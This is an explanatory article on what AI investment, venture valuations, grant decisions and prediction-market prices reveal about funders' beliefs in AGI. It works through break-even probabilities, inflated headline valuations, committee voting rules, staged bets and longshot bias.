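# What AI Funding Decisions Reveal About Beliefs in Radical Breakthroughs

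## How a funding decision can be read as a probability

Funding for artificial intelligence comes from investors and companies seeking profit, governments seeking scientific or military advantage, and philanthropists who want to do good, often by reducing the technology's risks. AI companies took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in American venture deals in the first nine months of 2026, or about $427 billion, according to Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*. The US government's civilian agencies budget a few billion dollars a year for AI research. Donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity where it does the most good and counts AI risk among its main causes, have a few hundred million dollars a year across all causes.

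Many people treat these sums as evidence about the future. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what someone wants or believes from what they choose rather than what they say. The method is appealing here because people can make predictions about AI without risking money, and often have something to sell, while an investor who is wrong loses money. So an observer works back from a price or a funding decision to the chance of success that would justify it, which is called the implied probability.

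The success in question is usually either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. AGI is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or human life on the scale of the industrial revolution, for good or ill. Definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, lists eight, and uses AGI for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The wording of the definition can move the median date in a survey of AI researchers by decades. It also matters for funding, since a laboratory could build AGI years before the AI has transformative effects or earns much money.

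### Two inferences

The more common argument is that spending shows belief. A Guardian article, *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), describes investors who expect a return on trillions of dollars, and calls AGI "a keystone of this financial promise" because it would do profitable work without the cost of human labour. Sarma and colleagues give a more careful version, which they call the "market weight signal". They treat the largest technology firms' investment as an "implicit forecast" and are impressed by its scale. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure, while the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, got roughly $500 million over a decade.

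The same review acknowledges weaknesses in this signal. The firms that spend the most also make the boldest predictions, so their spending does not independently confirm those predictions. A firm may spend because it would be ruined if a rival got to transformative AI first, regardless of when it expects that to happen. A few very rich companies may also have no better use for that much money. Either motive could lead people who think AGI is fairly unlikely to spend enormous sums.

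*The Prospect of an AI Winter* (Grunewald, 2023), a March 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong, makes the opposite argument, inferring from low spending that investors mostly were not betting on transformative AI. It argues that investors generally want their return within ten years, and that if they had expected AGI in the next 10 to 20 years they would have put in far more than "some measly hundreds of millions". When a reader objected that yearly AI investment was already at least $100 billion, so investors must expect something, Grunewald replied that the remark concerned single investments, like the $200 million or more that the chatbot company Character.AI had raised at a valuation of $1 billion, and added "(per investment)" to the sentence.

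Even if Grunewald was right that believers would spend heavily, heavy spenders may not be believers, because non-believers may spend heavily too. Suppose an observer initially sees a 10% chance that a company's directors expect AGI within ten years. Suppose also that directors who expect it would spend heavily nine times out of ten, and directors who do not would still do so six times out of ten, because rivals are spending or because ordinary AI products are profitable. Heavy spending then raises the 10% to only about 14%, while restraint would lower it to under 3%. These numbers are made up, but in general, heavy spending is weaker evidence of belief when non-believers have more reasons to spend.

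### The break-even probability

Belief comes in degrees, so a funding decision can be described by its break-even probability, the lowest chance of success at which the investment is worth making.

Take an investor who puts an amount I into a company. The company's post-money valuation, P, is the value implied by the price of its latest share sale, new money included, so the investor gets a fraction I/P of the company. Later the company will sell more shares to raise more money, and the investor's fraction will shrink. Call the proportion lost d, for dilution. If the company succeeds after T years it is worth V, and the investor's stake is worth (I/P)(1 − d)V. If it fails, the stake is worth nothing. The investor could have put the money elsewhere and wants an average return of r a year, so the investment must bring in I(1 + r)ᵀ on average. Writing p for the chance of success, the investment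 is worth making if

p × (I/P) × (1 − d)V ≥ I(1 + r)ᵀ

The amount invested appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

p ≥ P(1 + r)ᵀ / ((1 − d)V)

This bears directly on the exchange beneath Grunewald's post. One side pointed to the yearly total and the other to the size of a typical cheque, and neither number is in the formula. Someone who invests $10 million and someone who invests $10 billion at the same valuation need the same chance of success. The valuation is what matters. (Size comes back in if losing the money would really hurt the investor, or if the money itself improves the odds.)

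The return r must be an average over successes and failures. Venture investors often set a much higher target for each company they back because they know most will fail, so using that target in the formula counts the risk of failure twice.

A hypothetical laboratory has no revenue and a post-money valuation of $32 billion. Its investors want a return of 20% a year, expect to wait seven years and expect their ownership share to halve in that time. The last two assumptions are ordinary. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) reports that most successful venture-backed companies used to reach the stock market within three to eight years of their first venture funding, and that such companies typically create a new class of shares every 12 to 24 months. Four later rounds that each sold 16% of the company would leave an early investor with half of the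 original share.

A $100 million investment buys 0.31% of the laboratory, and dilution cuts that stake to 0.16%. If success means a company worth $10 trillion, more than twice what the chipmaker Nvidia was worth in January 2026, the diluted stake would then be worth about $15.6 billion. For an expected return of 20% a year over seven years, the $100 million has to become $358 million on average. Dividing $358 million by $15.6 billion gives a break-even probability of about 2.3%. If success means a company worth $1 trillion, the break-even probability is about 23%.

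Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is a real company much like this one. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note from the data firm PitchBook, lists SSI's valuation at $32 billion, with no revenue.

### One price, several unknowns

The same $32 billion price is therefore consistent with a belief of 2.3% or 23%, and an outsider can't tell from the price which is right. With the other assumptions fixed, the price determines only the product of p and V, which has to reach about $229 billion. A 2.3% chance of $10 trillion meets that requirement, and so does the certainty of a $229 billion company that never comes near AGI.

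The calculation so far also assumes that the laboratory either builds something extraordinary or ends up worthless, but real laboratories can end up in between. Suppose this one has a 30% chance of becoming an ordinary success worth $500 billion by selling useful software. After dilution, that chance is worth $75 billion on average to the existing shareholders (0.3 × 0.5 × $500 billion). They need $115 billion to earn their 20% a year, so the extraordinary outcome only has to supply the remaining $40 billion, and its break-even probability falls from 2.3% to about 0.8%. If the chance of ordinary success were 46%, the break-even probability would fall to zero, and even investors who thought AGI impossible could pay the full price.

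Changing one assumption at a time, with everything else as in the $10 trillion case, gives the following.

| Change to the invented laboratory | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
| Success worth $1 trillion | 23% |
| Required return of 10% a year | 1.2% |
| Required return of 30% a year | 4.0% |
| Payoff after 15 years | 9.9% |
| Dilution of 80% | 5.7% |
| 30% chance of an ordinary $500 billion success | 0.8% |

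These assumptions are all plausible, but they give probabilities ranging from under 1% to 23%. An outsider can't infer a single probability from the price alone, because that leaves one equation with at least five unknowns.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a much bigger example of how far a price can rise without any explicit bet on AGI. It was valued at $965 billion in June 2026. Rolfes calculates how the business would have to perform to justify that price. If shareholders want a return of 12% a year and cash flow grows 3% a year in the long run, the company needs $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) in 2030. That would require revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, and the low end is about seven times the mid-2026 rate. Rolfes points out that no software company has kept growing that fast at this scale, but the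 calculation doesn't include a probability of AGI.

We can't tell from the valuation what AI would have to be able to do to earn $345 billion a year. Someone who thinks only near-human AI could earn that much will read the valuation as a bet on something close to AGI, while someone who thinks it would be enough to make most office workers a good deal more productive will read it as a bet on a very good software company.

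Some funders also earn returns that the formula leaves out. In July 2026 Nvidia was to invest $5 billion in SSI and give it access to its new Vera Rubin hardware, as Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its 'closely guarded research'* (2026) reported. Nvidia gains a large user of its chips and a look at SSI's research, even if SSI never builds a superintelligence. If, say, 50 cents of each dollar invested came back as profit on chips, Nvidia's break-even probability would be half that of an investor who earned no such profit.

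### What a payment shows and what a refusal shows

An investment implies that the funder believes success has at least some minimum probability. If people who buy into the invented laboratory at $32 billion are thinking in these terms at all, they must believe the chance of success is at least the break-even probability. That probability depends on what they think success is worth. An observer who assumes a $1 trillion payoff would infer that they believe the chance is at least 23%, when they might believe it is 2.3% and that success is worth ten times as much. The safe method is to use the largest payoff the investors could plausibly be imagining and to count every other way the investment could make money. The minimum calculated this way tends to be low, so the price usually doesn't show that investors are confident of success.

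A refusal puts an upper limit on the probability an investor assigns to success, because an investor who thought success more likely than the break-even probability would have paid. This inference only works for someone who had the money to invest and would have kept a share of the gains. If a researcher is sure that AGI is coming but has no capital, their failure to invest reveals nothing about that belief. A refusal also reveals little if the investor expects competitors, customers or governments to end up with nine tenths of the value. The $10 trillion prize is then worth $1 trillion to that investor, who could turn the laboratory down while believing its chance of success was as high as 23%.

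Another problem with refusals, which counts against Grunewald's inference in particular, is that the p in the formula is the chance that this company succeeds. That can be far smaller than the chance that AGI arrives. With Character.AI's $1 billion valuation and the other assumptions unchanged, the formula gives a break-even probability of about 0.07%. An investor could therefore put the chance of AGI within seven years at 50% and still refuse, if they thought this start-up had less than about a one in 1,400 chance of being the winner.

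A low price is also weak evidence of what the buyers believe. Someone who buys at a $1 billion valuation may think the company is worth fifty times as much. The low price does suggest that nobody else with money was willing to bid more.

Timing also weakens the inference. Grunewald was writing about investors who might expect AGI in 10 to 20 years, and at 20% a year a long wait greatly raises the chance of success an investor needs. With a 15-year wait, the hypothetical laboratory needs a 9.9% chance, so an investor who put it at 5% would be right to refuse, even though most people would find that estimate startlingly high. The wait could also last longer than the research. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists from its use in products and its effects on the whole economy. They cite research finding that electrification raised productivity across American manufacturing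 two to four decades after factories first adopted it, though they doubt AI will be so slow. An investor can also sell early to someone else who believes in the technology, in which case T runs only until the sale.

Governments and philanthropists hold no shares, so the formula does not apply to them directly. They compare the good a dollar might do here with the good it might do elsewhere. A funder who sees a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade can sensibly devote a whole budget to preparing for it if the stakes are high and few others are paying. Such a budget therefore does not show that the funder expects transformative AI to arrive by then.

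### Why the headline valuation overstates the price

The formula takes P at face value, but P tends to be too high for private companies. Start-ups usually sell investors preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack, such as being paid first if the company is sold cheaply. The post-money valuation ignores this difference by multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, including the ordinary shares held by founders and employees.

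Gornall and Strebulaev use the payments company Square to show how investor protections can inflate a reported valuation. In October 2014 Square sold $150 million of new shares at $15.46 each. The press multiplied that price by Square's 388 million shares and options and reported a valuation of $6 billion. But the contract promised the new investors, ahead of all other shareholders, at least $15.46 a share if another company bought Square and at least $18.56 a share if Square listed on the stock market. Allowing for these protections, Gornall and Strebulaev put Square's fair value at $2.2 billion. A year later Square listed at $9 a share, and the protected investors received enough extra shares to give them $18.56 for each share they had bought.

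If the terms offered to new investors are generous enough, a company's reported valuation can rise while its fair value falls. SpaceX raised money in August 2008, after several failed launches and in the middle of a financial crisis, by promising the new investors twice their money back. Its reported valuation rose 36% from the previous round, but its fair value fell 67% according to Gornall and Strebulaev's model.

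Square was an extreme case, but the bias ran in the same direction throughout the sample. The published study, *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (2020), reports that valuations for 135 American private companies with headline values above $1 billion averaged 48% more than fair value, and 14 were more than double. A late draft, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019), reports that 30% of the companies had given their newest investors priority over everyone else and 15% had guaranteed them a return at a stock market listing. Nearly half, 65 companies, fell below $1 billion after the correction. Venture investors seem to know this, since 91% of those in a survey cited in the 2017 paper thought that such companies were overvalued.

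Protection of this kind lowers the probability of success that an investor needs to break even, because failure no longer means losing everything. If investors in the hypothetical laboratory were sure to get their money back after seven years if it failed, the break-even probability would fall from 2.3% to 1.7% with a $10 trillion prize, and from 23% to 18% with a $1 trillion prize. That is about the strongest protection short of a guaranteed profit. The terms of AI companies' funding rounds are mostly private, so outsiders can seldom adjust for this protection.

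Headline valuations also go out of date, because a private company's valuation changes only when it sells shares again. Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*, reports that in mid-2026 shares in companies that had last raised money in 2021 were reselling privately at a 59.1% discount. If the invented laboratory's shares fell that far while its headline valuation stayed at $32 billion, a new buyer would need about a 0.9% chance of success, but an observer using the headline valuation would still calculate 2.3%.

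## Whose beliefs the money records

The break-even formula assumes one investor who estimates the chance of success and spends their own money. AI companies rarely raise money that way. A researcher forms a view of what the technology will do, and a founder, sometimes the same person, turns that view into a pitch. A partner at a venture firm judges the pitch and takes it to colleagues. If the firm invests, most of the money belongs to outside investors called limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, who may have committed it before the start-up existed. The investment may therefore reflect little of the researcher's original estimate.

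### From a forecast to a cheque

The best evidence on the middle of this chain is *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019), a survey that uses answers from 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms, which managed 63% of American venture assets. The researchers emailed it to business school alumni, members of the industry's trade association and investors listed in a commercial database between November 2015 and March 2016. Response rates ran from 4% for the database to 37% for one school's alumni, and the sample probably leans towards successful firms. The survey also predates the current AI boom.

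Partners tend to judge people more than businesses. Asked for the most important factor in choosing an investment, 47% of firms named the management team, and 37% named something about the business, such as the product or the market. If a researcher believes AGI is 5% likely, the partner is therefore largely judging the researcher rather than the belief. An impression of the researcher may not be a good guide. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied more than 8,000 deals that one early-stage firm considered. The team predicted which start-ups got their first funding, but market and product better explained long-term success. *Venture Capital (Mis)Allocation in the Age of AI* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2022) used French data and found that investors favoured founders who resembled the most successful founders. They backed some companies that an algorithm could predict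 would do badly and turned down others that it could predict would do well.

A fifth of the firms in the Gompers survey, and 31% of those that invest only at early stages, did not forecast a company's cash flows. Almost half of the investors said they often decide by gut feeling, according to the 2016 working paper on the survey. Firms that did forecast typically looked three or four years ahead. An investor who forecasts only four years ahead could believe that AGI is certain in ten years, or that it is impossible, and make the same forecast.

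Setting a price doesn't require an estimate of success either. About half of the firms worked out a valuation from the amount they were investing and the share they wanted to own. If a start-up needs $10 million and the firm wants 20% of it, the post-money valuation is $50 million, whatever anyone thinks of the technology. The price shows only that the firm thinks the company is worth $50 million. And 80% of the investors considered the valuations of comparable companies important, so a high price for one AI laboratory helps to raise the price of the next. Many high valuations may therefore reflect far fewer independent judgments.

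Holding shares in an expensive company doesn't show that an investor thinks the price is fair. In this survey, 91% of respondents called companies worth over $1 billion overvalued, and investors who held stakes in such companies were as likely to say so as those who didn't. Many holders had presumably bought earlier at lower prices, so they need not have knowingly overpaid.

Funding is even weaker evidence of belief when investors spend other people's money. Suppose a venture firm invests $10 million of its limited partners' money in a laboratory that has a 5% chance of returning 15 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. The investment returns $7.5 million on average, so the limited partners can expect to lose money. If the firm keeps a fifth of any profit, as is common, it earns $1.4 million on average. Firms have reasons to hold back, since their share is usually calculated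 on the whole fund and a bad record makes the next fund harder to raise. But a partner at the firm may sensibly back a company at odds they would never accept with their own savings.

### One convinced partner

When partners disagree about a deal, the firm's voting rule determines whose estimate counts. Suppose five partners are considering the hypothetical $32 billion laboratory, which needs a 2.3% chance of becoming a $10 trillion company. Their estimates of that chance are 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 12%.

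| Rule | Estimate that must reach 2.3% | Does the firm invest? |
|---|---|---|
| One partner is enough | Highest, 12% | Yes |
| Average estimate | Mean, 3.1% | Yes |
| Majority vote | Median, 1% | No |
| Unanimous vote | Lowest, 0.2% | No |

Large venture firms often use the first rule for very young companies. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues surveyed the 55 largest American venture firms for *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (2020), and 35 responded. For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60% let a single partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% allowed it unless someone vetoed the deal. At the next stage only 20% let one partner decide, and for more mature companies most firms wanted a majority or a consensus.

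*Catching outliers* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) reports that venture capital firms that let a single partner approve an investment say they do so to catch outliers. The argument depends on a few start-ups earning most of the returns. In the paper's model, each partner sees a different aspect of a company, and the greatest successes tend to be extraordinary in one respect and mediocre in the rest, so a majority would vote them down. In a numerical example, a fund with five partners makes 25 investments. Its chance of at least one tenfold return is 55.7% if a single partner can decide, 20.2% under majority voting and 15% under unanimity. The advantage of letting one partner decide disappears if partners push pet projects for their own benefit.

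The Gompers survey seems to point the other way, since about half of its firms required a unanimous vote. But those firms tended to be small, and the question covered seed and later deals together. Partners may also vote yes out of deference. Malenko and colleagues asked how voting worked informally and found that at the seed stage, one enthusiastic partner was enough to bring the others along in 90% of committees, so a unanimous vote may reflect one person's belief.

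### Sceptics have nowhere to bet

Even if every firm decided by majority, a founder whom one firm turns down can go to another. Suppose the median investor puts the laboratory's chance of success at 0.5%, and one investor in twenty puts it at 2.3% or more. If the founder approaches one investor at random, the chance of getting funded is 5%. With twenty investors it is 64%, and with fifty it is 92%. Nobody's opinion has changed. (The calculation treats the investors' opinions as independent. A careful investor would also wonder why so many others had said no.)

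Sceptics can decline to buy shares in a private company, but they can't easily push the price down. Investors who think a listed company is overpriced can sell it short by borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less, but a private company's shares are seldom available to borrow. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that when investors disagree and cannot sell short, the optimists set the price and shares become overvalued. A wider spread of opinion then raises the price even if the average opinion stays the same.

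The stock market offers a test because some listed shares are hard to borrow and therefore hard to short. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* (Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu, 2006) found that shares were significantly overvalued when investors disagreed strongly and short selling was limited, but not systematically overvalued when only one of these conditions held. *Optimists, pessimists and stock prices* (Daniel, Klos and Rottke, 2023), a review, describes how such limits can keep pessimists out of the market and lead to overpricing. Some researchers who measure disagreement differently have found no such effect. Still, private AI companies seem especially likely to be overpriced in this way, because opinions about AGI differ enormously and shorting these companies is close to impossible.

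The most hopeful investor sets the price only if they can afford the whole round. Venture firms shared an average of 65% of their deals with other firms, and 39% of investors in the Gompers survey gave limited capital as the main reason. A laboratory raising $10 billion has to persuade many more investors than one raising $10 million, so its price has to be low enough to attract some less hopeful ones. A very large round therefore shows more widespread belief than a small one at the same valuation.

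### What prices show when sceptics can bet

In a prediction market, people can bet for or against an event. They buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people commonly read a price of 10 cents as a 10% probability. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) asked what such prices show about traders' beliefs. He assumed that each trader has a fixed budget, that budgets are unrelated to beliefs, and that traders care only about their average winnings. Under these assumptions, anyone who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies spends their whole budget on "yes" contracts, and everyone else spends theirs on "no" contracts.

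Suppose 100 traders each bet $1 in a market where a "yes" contract costs 10 cents and a "no" contract costs 90 cents. Every "yes" needs a matching "no". Ten traders betting on "yes" buy 100 contracts, and the other ninety buy 100 contracts on "no", so the market balances. No other split would balance at that price. The price therefore equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies.

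Suppose 100 traders stake equal amounts on whether an event will happen, and a contract that pays $1 if it does trades at 10 cents. Ten of them have bet on the event and ninety against it, but the price doesn't show how far above or below 10% their beliefs are. The ninety might think the event almost impossible while the ten think its chance is barely over 10%, which makes the average belief about 1%. Or the ninety might put it just under 10% while the ten are certain it will happen, which makes the average about 19%. In general, with equal stakes, a price p is compatible with any average between p² and 2p − p². When the price is under 50 cents, most traders think the event is less likely than the price implies.

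Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that people don't usually bet everything on a small difference of opinion. They assumed logarithmic utility, which means that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich. Someone with $100 who thinks the event 12% likely would then spend about $2 on "yes" contracts at 10 cents, while someone who thinks it 40% likely would spend about $33. Because bets grow in proportion to the gap between a trader's belief and the price, the price settles exactly at the average belief, or at an average weighted by wealth if richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones.

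Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the gap was usually small under other plausible attitudes to risk, typically within one percentage point when beliefs were spread over a range of ten points. They also compared market prices for American football games with about 1,320 forecasts per game from players in a contest, and the prices were close to the average forecast. They call Manski's assumptions a "worst-case scenario". Manski had warned that his results might not hold under different assumptions, and suggested asking people directly for their probabilities. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that a price can predict an event well without being anyone's average belief.

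Wolfers and Zitzewitz make a good case that prices in ordinary prediction markets are close to traders' average belief, but they say that prices are less reliable near $0 or $1, when opinions vary widely or when something restricts trading. All three problems arise with bets on AGI. Suppose ninety investors put a laboratory's chance of building AGI at 1% and ten put it just over 10%. The average is 1.9%, which is also the price in the kind of market Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe. Under Manski's assumptions, the price is 10%. If the laboratory is a private company and the ten optimists have enough money to compete for its shares, the share price will also reflect a 10% chance, because the other ninety have no way to bet against it.

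### Public money and the average reviewer

Public agencies usually ask several outside experts to score each research proposal, then fund the highest-scoring proposals until the money runs out. These reviewers know more about the science than a venture partner does, but they may be harder on new ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned reviewers to medical research proposals, for a total of 2,130 pairings. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Because assignment was random, the lower scores for novel proposals can't be explained by those proposals going to stricter reviewers. The reviewers may still have been right, since novel projects may fail more often.

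Averaging reviewers' scores makes it even harder for a proposal that divides opinion to get funded. A reviewer who thinks an idea could change the world can usually give it only the top score, which a very good routine project can also get. An investor with the same opinion can offer it ten times as much money as the routine project.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), an American agency for risky energy research, collects reviewers' scores but lets a programme director choose which proposals to fund. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, most of which had two to four reviewers. They calculated that if the agency had followed the average scores, 55% of 165 completed projects would not have been funded. Choosing at random would have made that figure about 69%, so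 the directors weren't ignoring the reviewers.

Among proposals with the same average score, directors favoured those that reviewers disagreed about. With the lowest score held constant, an extra point from the most favourable reviewer, on a five-point scale, raised the chance of selection by about 16 percentage points, while an extra point from the least favourable reviewer made almost no difference. Similarly, a former director recalls in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Attacks on ARPA-E Endanger US Energy Innovation* that staff kept proposals with "at least one extremely enthusiastic reader". But when Goldstein and Kearney added the median score to the comparison, it had about three times the effect of the highest score.

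Low-scoring projects did as well as the others on publications, patents and commercial progress. This is weak evidence about breakthroughs because the data end in early 2016. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

Staff at funding agencies don't always use their freedom to fund projects without ordinary peer review. The US National Science Foundation once let its staff spend up to 5% of its budget on exploratory grants this way, but they spent about 0.6%, according to the Good Science Project, which publishes a newsletter on science funding. ARPA-E hires its directors for three-year terms, so they have less reason to build a record of safe choices.

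### The same opinions, opposite decisions

Suppose again that one expert in twenty is convinced that an idea will work. A panel of three that votes by majority approves it 0.7% of the time. A programme director who needs only one of three reviewers to be convinced approves it 14% of the time, and a founder who can approach fifty investors with the same spread of opinion finds a backer 92% of the time. The same idea can therefore get heavy venture funding and little public funding even if investors and public reviewers hold identical beliefs about it.

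Seed funding for AI laboratories reflects the beliefs of the most optimistic investors, so a laboratory can raise it even if the median expert expects it to fail. Later rounds that need billions of dollars and the agreement of whole partnerships come closer to the median investor's view, though only among investors who chose to consider an AI company. Peer-reviewed grants come closest to the median expert's view, although reviewers mark down novel proposals. Decisions by programme directors, such as those at ARPA-E, fall between the median and the most favourable opinion. Both investors and grant panels judge individual projects, not the prospects of AGI in general.

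## Longshot bias, skewed returns and staged bets

A funder may rationally back a project that will probably fail, because one huge success can pay for many failures. Or the funder may overpay for a small chance of a large prize, a tendency economists call longshot bias. Because both kinds of funder can invest the same amount, an observer who assumes the investment was rational will infer too high a probability of success when the funder has overpaid.

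### A few companies earn most of the money

Most start-ups fail, even those that venture capitalists choose. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014) reviews research on about 22,000 venture-backed American start-ups founded between 1987 and 2008. In almost three-quarters of them, the founders' shares ended up worth nothing, but a few companies worth billions raised the average value of a founder's stake to $5.8 million. Investors usually get paid before founders when a company sells cheaply, so they lose everything less often than founders do.

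A handful of very large winners, such as SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, account for a growing share of venture capital returns, according to *Chasing Outliers* by iCapital, an investment firm with an interest in the subject. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) studied more than 100,000 people who have worked at American venture firms and found that success among them is also extremely concentrated.

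AI has strengthened this pattern. At the end of 2025, ten companies made up 51.8% of the combined value of all American unicorns (private companies worth over $1 billion), up from 18.5% in 2022, according to PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report*. The share was higher in 2016, at 53.1%. Investment was also concentrated in 2025, when half of the money in American venture deals went into 0.05% of the deals (Fortune, 2026).

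How much an early investment is worth on average depends heavily on how quickly the chances fall as the returns get larger. AngelList, a platform for investing in start-ups, found that its own deals fit a power law. In a power law, each doubling of the return cuts the chance of reaching it by the same proportion. Suppose a return twice as large is always 35% as likely. The average investment then returns about 1.9 times as much as the median one. If a return twice as large is 45% as likely, the average is about 4.2 times the median. At 50% or more the average has no limit, and any start-up would be worth buying at any price. (Real companies can't be worth more than the whole economy, so the average does have a limit.)

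No single fund has enough huge successes to tell 35% from 45%. Two investors can therefore agree on how an ordinary start-up will do and still differ more than twofold on the value of a portfolio of start-ups. Either might pay a high price for a company that will probably fail, even without a taste for gambling.

### Paying a little to find out

Investors can also make an unlikely project worthwhile by paying for it in stages, which *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) examines. Suppose an idea has a 5% chance of working. A funder can spend $1 million on a test that shows whether it works. Turning the idea into a product costs another $20 million and, if the idea works, earns $200 million.

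A funder who commits the whole $21 million at the start gets back an average of $10 million (5% of $200 million), for an average loss of $11 million. A funder who runs the test first and stops if it fails always pays $1 million. One time in twenty, they also pay the remaining $20 million and receive $200 million, a gain of $180 million. The staged bet is worth an average of $8 million (0.05 × $180 million − $1 million).

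| Funder's estimate of the chance | Value if the funder tests first | Value if the funder commits everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +$0.8 million | −$19 million |
| 5% | +$8 million | −$11 million |
| 20% | +$35 million | +$19 million |
| 50% | +$89 million | +$79 million |

The break-even probability is about 0.6% for the staged bet and 10.5% for the full commitment. A payment of $1 million therefore shows only that the funder puts the chance above 0.6%. It doesn't show doubt, because someone who puts the chance at 50% would also do better to test first. Unless delay would let a rival win, investors who expected AGI would also have had reason to start small. This is another problem for Grunewald's argument that they would have put in far more than hundreds of millions.

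The test doesn't have to be perfect. If it always passes a good idea but also passes one bad idea in ten, the funder goes ahead 14.5% of the time instead of 5%, and the staged bet is still worth $6.1 million. The bet loses value if a project can pass its test but fail to raise the next payment. In a start-up, the first investors also can't count on funding the second stage at cost, because the share price rises after good news, so they profit mainly from the shares they already own.

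When investors fund a company in stages, their later payments are better evidence of belief than their early ones. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) reports that early deals carry more risk and more upside, while outcomes for companies in their fourth large funding round or later cluster around the median. At that late stage, the median valuation of AI companies before the new investment was roughly three times that of other companies. Investors who pay such prices have seen the early test results and still need a very large success.

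For AGI, a cheap and conclusive test may not exist. A laboratory can train a small model to check a new method, but may have to pay for a much larger one to find out whether the method still works at that scale. When the test costs billions, funders have to be more confident of success before they pay for it.

### Long odds at the racetrack

Horse racing is a clean test of whether people overpay for longshots, because every race has a result and the odds are public. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) covers all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5% of the money staked, betting at random lost 23%, and betting on horses at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61%.

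A winning $1 bet at 100 to 1 returns $101, including the stake. If such bets lose 61% on average, they return 39 cents on the dollar, so these horses win about 0.39% of the time (0.39 divided by 101). The odds imply a chance of one in 101, or about 1%, so reading them as a probability would overstate the horse's chance by a factor of about 2.6.

Part of that gap comes from the track's cut. If 100-to-1 horses returned 77 cents on the dollar, as random bets do, they would win about 0.76% of the time, so bettors still overrate them by a factor of roughly two.

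Snowberg and Wolfers also tested why bettors overpay for longshots. Bettors might judge the chances correctly and enjoy the risk, or they might misjudge small chances. Both explanations fit the simple bets equally well, so the researchers looked at exactas, which are bets on which horse will finish first and which second. An exacta is always a fairly long shot, so a bettor who enjoys risk should overpay for it. A bettor who misjudges small chances and considers the two horses one at a time should overpay much less if neither horse is a longshot. The misjudgment model came closer to the actual price for 58% of 197,551 exactas, and for 71% of bets on the first three horses in order.

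### Longshots in prediction markets

Prediction markets cover questions more like those about AI, and their evidence is mixed. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined more than 300,000 prices from the American exchange Kalshi between 2021 and April 2025. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. This longshot bias appeared in every year, although it may have weakened in 2025, and it was no smaller in heavily traded markets or for the largest trades.

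Traders who notice the error have little to gain from correcting it. If a 5-cent contract has a 3% chance of paying $1, its buyers lose 40% on average. Someone who bets against it puts up 95 cents for an average profit of 2 cents, or about 2%.

On Polymarket, a larger exchange, the average return on longshots depends on how the bets are weighted. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent on them, but so much of that money went to a few events that the true figure could lie anywhere between a loss of 47% and a gain of 8%. The loss was 6.3% when every question counted equally. When the researchers grouped related questions into events, such as all the candidates in one election, and counted every event equally, longshots gained 4.1%.

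The bias also varied by subject. Longshots on technology questions lost 20.7% when each question counted equally and 18.9% when weighted by money spent, though the second figure could be due to chance. Longshots on sports showed no such losses. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites earlier studies that found the reverse bias in baseball and ice hockey betting, where favourites were overpriced. Longshot prices are therefore often too high, but no fixed correction works in every market.

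### Correcting the implied probability

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students to choose repeatedly between a gamble with known odds and a sure sum of money. A 1% chance of $200 is worth $2 on average, but the median student valued it the same as a certain $10.

Tversky and Kahneman summarised the choices with a weighting function, which turns the true probability p into the weight w(p) that people give it when they choose:

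w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, people don't distort probabilities. Lower values mean more distortion, and the median estimate for gains was 0.61. At that value, people treat a 1% chance like 5.5%, a 10% chance like 19% and a 50% chance like 42%.

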